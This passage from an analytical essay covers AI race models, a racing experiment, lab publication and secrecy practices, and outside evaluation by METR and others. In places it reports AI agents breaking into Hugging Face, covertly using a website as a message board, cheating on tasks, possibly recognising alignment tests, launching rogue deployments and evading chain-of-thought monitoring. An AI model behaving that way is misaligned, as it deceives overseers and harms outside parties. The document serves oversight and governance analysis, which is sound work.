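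Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. In the example above, *α* could be 0.4 and *β* 0.2, making this cutoff 0.2. A believed hazard of 0.15 lies between the two cutoffs, so the firms might both pace or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If *α* were 0.25 and *β* 0.05, the higher cutoff would be 0.125, and permanent racing by both firms would not be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

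A publication that makes pacing worthwhile may therefore change nothing if each firm still expects the other to race. Something else has to change that expectation, such as a public commitment, an agreement or a visible slowdown by the leader. In one equilibrium, each firm paces as long as the other does, because a single breach by either would lead both to race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms agree about the hazard. If a paper persuaded only one of them, that firm would face a rival that still wanted to race, and it might well race too. The usual fear that a cautious laboratory will slow down alone applies to laboratories whose staff or managers care about more than profit and don't want to cause a disaster themselves. A laboratory that cares only about profit has little reason to slow down alone.

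### What secrecy does to pacing

Pacing by mutual threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh extended the model so that each firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys an AI system, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices, the racing firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

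The table applies their formulas to the same example, with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3.

| Believed hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Possible equilibria if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| 0.11 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Racing or pacing | About 6 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | About 3 years |
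| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing only | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is just above the lower cutoff. A firm that could hide its progress for a year would gain by cheating at a hazard of 0.11, but not at 0.15.

In this model, publishing capabilities helps firms restrain each other, whereas in the 2016 model it can make them more reckless. The difference comes from what a firm can do with the information. If two teams learn that they are close and must then choose their precautions once and for all, each has a reason to take fewer. If they can watch each other and respond, the same information lets each check that the other is still showing restraint.

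Laboratories can get this benefit without publishing everything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as METR, could track models before deployment. The evaluator could tell rivals how far a company had got without telling them how to copy its work.

### The two-player experiment

Real people don't always behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against an opponent who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe.

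The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

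The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the results did not support them. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%. A separate test of how willing people were to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. Being one step ahead would lower a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 43%. The effect was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048), but not without that control (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect disappeared or reversed.

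The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. When the players were level and a player had just played Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. At that ratio, a 50% chance would become about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

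If laboratories behaved the same way, a company might become less careful after a benchmark result showed it was behind, or after news that a rival had cut corners. The second possibility is a particular concern for critical safety research, because such research can include reports that a competitor released a model without proper tests. News about danger might have less effect than Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

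But the experiment did not test disclosure, because all the players could see their opponent's progress and previous moves. We don't know how they would have behaved with less information. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both firms. People playing for points in a short online game are also a poor substitute for company directors with lawyers and investors.

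### More firms and larger prizes

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a model to study how the number of companies competing at the frontier affects safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of disaster rises. Firms may continue even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part.

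In one model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Self-critical publication could help bring this about if it makes the commitment more believable. A company that has described a fault in detail and said what it will repair before continuing may find it harder to race ahead quietly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company's restraint might achieve. In the model, three laboratories compete from when a model can automate machine-learning engineering until a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research. Reaching that point early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value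 of all three.

| What the laboratories do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same research share for all three | 69 months | 6% |

To explain these differences, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A laboratory choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. The prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing laboratory will delay for a month only if doing so lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points.

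In this example, if one laboratory cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would only partly match this restraint, reducing their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is just over a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

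Gan also found that when safety research became more productive, racing laboratories sped up, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk from the better research.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each laboratory would also take into account all the danger its work added, because that work would make everyone's models more dangerous.

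This seems to contradict the worry that sharing methods speeds up development. It does so because the model assumes that the shared frontier advances according to the laboratories' average effort. Three laboratories that share every discovery therefore move no faster than one working alone at the same effort. In reality, they would avoid repeating each other's experiments and could build on each other's ideas. Gan acknowledges other differences between the model's complete sharing and real publication, including delays, research that stays private and foreign competitors who read the results.

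The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the model's laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real laboratories race that fast. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still reduced it, to 3.8%, but the drop in percentage points was less than a third as large.

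### Where real laboratories differ from the models

The modellers choose a hazard, a prize or a rule about who can see what, and then work out how firms would behave. None of these models measures the effect of any actual publication. The rise in the believed hazard from 0.05 to 0.15 is invented. Nobody has measured how much OpenAI's disclosures in July 2026 changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk, or established whether Anthropic has a single estimate.

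The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising, whereas real laboratories disagree about both. The model's threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, although real laboratories do much of the work on safety themselves, using money they earn from their AI models.

Assuming that a disaster would hit every developer is another simplification. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed outside companies and led to investigations of OpenAI, while OpenAI's rivals kept their customers. A finding about that kind of accident might give the developer responsible a reason to slow down, but give its competitors very little reason to do so. It would affect every developer's incentives only if they all took it as a warning of something much worse.

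In the version with hidden progress, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only deployed models are dangerous. That assumption fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company that races in secret puts itself and everyone else at risk immediately, which might make secret racing less attractive than Fudenberg and Koh calculate.

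The models also treat each firm's speed as its own choice, but a follower's speed often depends on the leader. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones and would have been 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven efficiency gains and read about promising techniques. If American laboratories released new models six months later, Chinese laboratories would have six months less of new material to learn from. ChinaTalk concluded that a slowdown was more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. Because the race models assume a rival can always go at full speed, they may exaggerate what a leader loses by slowing.

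### OpenAI's pre-training measurements

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released perplexity figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Laboratories usually guard such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The release disclosed capability, in the sense used in race models, and was not critical safety research because it did not report a fault in any model. Pachocki nevertheless hoped it would help companies pace development.

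The figures are log-perplexities, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
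| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, set partly by this measure, and not pass it until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would replace a vague safety threshold with one that rivals could see each other cross.

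The data might also alarm or encourage competitors. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI doing the work.

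A rival could read OpenAI's disclosure as a reason either to agree to limits quickly or to hurry. Anthropic's first visible response came on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) released the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures. Anthropic had decided to delay its next model before OpenAI published, so the disclosure did not cause that delay. The exchange made both companies' progress more visible, but there is no evidence yet that it slowed either of them.

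Visible figures help rivals restrain each other only if the figures measure the right thing. Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies test on different data. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan's reply gave examples of how poorly perplexity can track capability. OpenAI's o3 had a log-perplexity of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

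A firm that wanted to race under such a limit could therefore shift its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning while appearing to keep its promise. IT之家 reported that Kaplan warned of this shift and said it was dangerous because faulty training environments can teach a model to chase scores, as Anthropic had seen with Mythos Preview. He preferred a combination of checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies.

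## How laboratories decide what to publish, delay or withhold

OpenAI could have kept its perplexity figures secret. A laboratory that finds a fault in its own model can usually keep it secret too, and has more reason to, because a damaging finding can lead to lawsuits as well as help competitors. Laboratories usually publish part of what they find, and they decide how much to release, when to release it and which outsiders may see the rest.

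### Who gains and who pays

| Effect of publishing a damaging finding | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and officials trust the laboratory's other claims more | The laboratory | Less candid rivals |
| Researchers prefer to work there | The laboratory | Laboratories that restrict publication |
| Outsiders check the finding and correct mistakes | The laboratory and its users | Nobody, usually |
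| Other laboratories repair the same fault | Their users and the public | Those laboratories, briefly |
| People sue, or governments investigate | People the fault harmed | The laboratory |
| Customers leave | Rivals | The laboratory |
| A criticised rival retaliates | The rival, perhaps | The laboratory and its staff |
| Details help rivals build better models | Rivals | The laboratory |
| Details help attackers | Attackers | Users and anyone the attackers target |

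A laboratory that publishes a fault in its own model bears most of the burden, while other companies' users get much of the benefit. A company that cares only about its income will therefore publish less than would be best for everyone.

But keeping quiet about a fault can also cost a laboratory money, so even a selfish company might publish it. As an invented example, suppose that publishing would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales and bring in $6 million through trust and easier hiring, for a net loss of $4 million. If the laboratory kept quiet and someone exposed the fault later, it would lose $30 million. Publishing is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is above about 13%.

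A fault is most likely to be exposed when it has harmed someone outside the company, since outsiders don't see faults that appear only in internal tests. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help, and Google reported Gemini's break-ins after a journalist asked about them.

When a laboratory finds a fault in a rival's model, most of these harms fall on the rival, though the laboratory still risks retaliation. It can report the fault to the rival, the public or an outside evaluator. Before telling anyone, it has good reason to run the same test on its own models. In the blackmail study, models from several companies behaved in the same way, so a laboratory that criticised only its rivals could have embarrassed itself.

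### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad compared with others.

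One researcher told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked both the paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses and another showing that Gemini was less safe than its rivals. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

If the researcher was right, DeepMind was not only hiding its own faults, since the second paper would have embarrassed OpenAI. It may have wanted to avoid an exchange of hostile papers. But if every laboratory avoids criticising the others for this reason, the public learns less about all of them.

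Six months is also a long delay for a finding about a particular model. At the recent rate, the best models gain about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, and the developer may have replaced the model in the paper. Other researchers can still learn about a type of fault from a late paper, but it can't affect the release of a model already on sale.

Secrecy might slow frontier development. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* listed private research among the things slowing AI, because companies can learn less from each other's papers. This reasoning applies mainly to methods for building models, not to reports of faults.

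DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the stricter publication rules, though the rules were probably a minor cause. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from the company Zeki Data on hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the losses coincided with the new rules. However, the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed better-paid offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

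Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned from DeepMind over Google's military work, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement that he said "forbids any criticism forever". Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, and it removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new employees. Google did not say whether it would change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from disclosing a danger to health and safety, for example. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but feared it would intimidate people anyway.

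Google had a similar dispute in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the first facial-analysis audit, was working there when she co-wrote a paper on the ethics of large models. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, Google demanded that she retract the paper and remove her name, then fired her. Google said she had resigned. The paper came out anyway, and the dispute probably brought it more readers.

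### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

In December 2025, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quoted the farewell message of Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September. He wrote that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

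A forecast of job losses doesn't show that any model is unsafe, so this is only indirect evidence about how laboratories handle safety findings. It does suggest that some staff thought unwelcome results were harder to publish.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

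The researchers disputed this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI had actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. All three researchers denied leaking confidential information.

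The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI told the newspaper that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said the company had instead told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

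Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence. METR had already published its report on Hugging Face, so the case is not a clear example of a suppressed finding. It does show why safety information and trade secrets are hard to separate. The three researchers worried about designs that would let a model reason without writing its steps down. Such a design would be a safety problem, and its details would be among the company's most valuable secrets.

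Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If so, the dismissals could make faults harder to find, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

OpenAI has also been accused more directly of keeping quiet about an incident in which agents used a German website as a message board. METR and Redwood's investigation could not settle this, because it covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI told the Journal that it had wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property, which would explain hiding a model's design but not excluding earlier incidents. It did later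 notify many organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity.

### Why a candid laboratory can look worse

Suppose two laboratories each have models with 40 serious faults, and each finds 20 of them. One publishes 80% of the faults it finds and the other publishes 10%. Because people are watching, both repair every fault they publish, but they repair only half of those they keep private.

| | Candid laboratory | Quiet laboratory |
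|---|---|---|
| Serious faults at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Faults found | 20 | 20 |
| Faults published | 16 | 2 |
| Faults repaired | 18 | 11 |
| Faults left | 22 | 29 |

Suppose two laboratories start with 20 faults each, and one publishes 16 while the other publishes 2. The first ends up safer, but someone who counted published faults would think it eight times as dangerous. Outsiders could correct the error if they knew that the first published 80% of its faults and the second 10%, but they don't know those shares. The second laboratory can also choose to publish its two mildest faults, which would make it look better still.

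The same problem affects evidence about whether damaging findings slow development. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 findings, slows down after five and carries on after the other 15. It publishes four of the five that led to a slowdown, because they make it look responsible, and three of the other 15. Outsiders would see it slow down after four findings out of seven, or 57%, when the true figure is 25%. They would underestimate the figure if the laboratory kept most of its slowdowns private, perhaps to avoid worrying investors.

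Outside evaluators don't always remove this bias. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to stop. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its private information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can learn about the industry from the report but can't tell which company is least safe.

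One remedy is to choose the tests in advance and publish every result. This works better if companies can't see the questions and train for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a privately run safety test from the industry group MLCommons, and quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Even then, the bias can return if a company can stop publication after a bad result.

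### METR's review of a risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning actions it takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator can add when it has access to information the public doesn't.

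Anthropic gave METR the full report on 11 February, and METR asked more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two of its significant objections and six minor ones.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the reasoning. One major objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better in them. METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed similar behaviour.

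The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had at first said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR found the original answers in Anthropic's system card, so careful readers could have made this criticism without access to nonpublic information.

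Private information mattered more in another case. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious tasks when told to. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported, which would make the published result too alarming. METR became slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in the report's other experiments.

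Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought the company could safely have released part of one passage. Anthropic also had METR reword a minor criticism that revealed too much about how the model was trained.

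Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. However, readers of a published review can't know whether a company has blocked others. The number of redactions can also mislead readers about how much evidence is hidden from them. METR had no redactions to assess in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), which covered a later Anthropic report, yet Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

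The review improved Anthropic's argument but could not delay the model's release, because the model had already been on sale for weeks. METR counted the absence of a major incident in those weeks as evidence that the model was safe. Evaluators have to start earlier if they want their findings to affect a release.

### Options between full publication and silence

| Option | Speed of repair | Public pressure | Fear of losing the lead |
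|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | Fast everywhere, but attackers learn of the fault too | Strongest | High if rivals stay silent |
| Publication after a delay | Fast if there is a deadline | Later, perhaps after the developer has replaced the model | Lower |
| Publication with redactions | Fast if others can still recognise the fault | Weaker if the evidence is missing | Lower, because methods stay secret |
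| Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Potentially fast at member companies | None | Moderate, because rivals learn about the fault |
| Reciprocal testing | Fast at both companies | Some, on both | Low between the partners |
| Outside review | Depends on when it starts and whether the company acts | Some, if the reviewer can publish | Low if the reviewer keeps secrets |
| Evaluators inside the company | Potentially fastest, because they can find faults during training | Depends on their right to publish | Low, apart from the risk of leaks |
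| Legal duty on all developers | Fast if the law sets deadlines | Strong if reports are public | Low between the companies it covers |
| Silence | Depends on the laboratory, with no repairs elsewhere | None unless someone exposes the fault | Lowest |

Delaying publication works best when the researchers who find a flaw set a deadline, as those who extracted ChatGPT's training data did. By contrast, OpenAI controlled the terms of a pilot review by METR and Redwood that ended on 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out ten weeks later. The wait gave OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses before attackers could read about them. But OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently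 disclose what it had removed. When redactions are marked, readers can at least see that something is missing.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. If one member found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, the others could also fix it before criminals learned of it. But the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or whether they act on it. Customers and legislators therefore won't know to complain if a member ignores a warning.

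Reciprocal testing puts more equal pressure on two companies. If each publishes faults that the other needs two weeks to fix, neither gains a lead, although a third company might gain on both. The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic followed this pattern, but only because both agreed to take part.

An outside reviewer can also improve a laboratory's tests before a release. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss, METR made 17 recommendations about how OpenAI measured the model's dangerous abilities. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Such review matters especially for an open-weight model, which OpenAI could not recall later.

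Outside reviewers can also check a laboratory's account of its own mistakes. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of a study admitting that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, as Anthropic had. Publishing a review alongside such a study gives readers a second opinion on whether the company has understood its mistake.

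Evaluators inside a company can see far more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine this information and publish their conclusions.

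Under the new terms, Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings, as it could in the February review. It could require narrow redactions, but METR could object to them publicly. Customer data and model designs remained off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

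OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Another evaluator, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they fell well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. None of the evaluators would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

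The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had seen nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works inside several rival laboratories would be a valuable target for spies. Having the evaluator use company equipment on company premises, as in OpenAI's pilot, reduces this risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on its host.

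A legal duty on all developers to publish their faults deals most directly with the fear of losing customers to a rival that discloses less. In the earlier example, publishing cost a laboratory $10 million and brought it $6 million. Suppose $7 million of that cost was lost sales. If every rival also had to publish its faults, fewer customers would leave, and the lost sales might fall to $2 million. Publishing would then cost $5 million, less than the $6 million it brought in. The laboratory could not make this saving alone, because it depends on rivals' disclosures.

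The reporting duty would not remove the fear of foreign companies that the law doesn't cover, and reports that went only to a regulator would put little public pressure on anyone. A law that covered only known faults would also reward laboratories for testing less. To avoid that, the law would have to require tests as well as reports, and let someone outside the company check that the company had run the tests properly.
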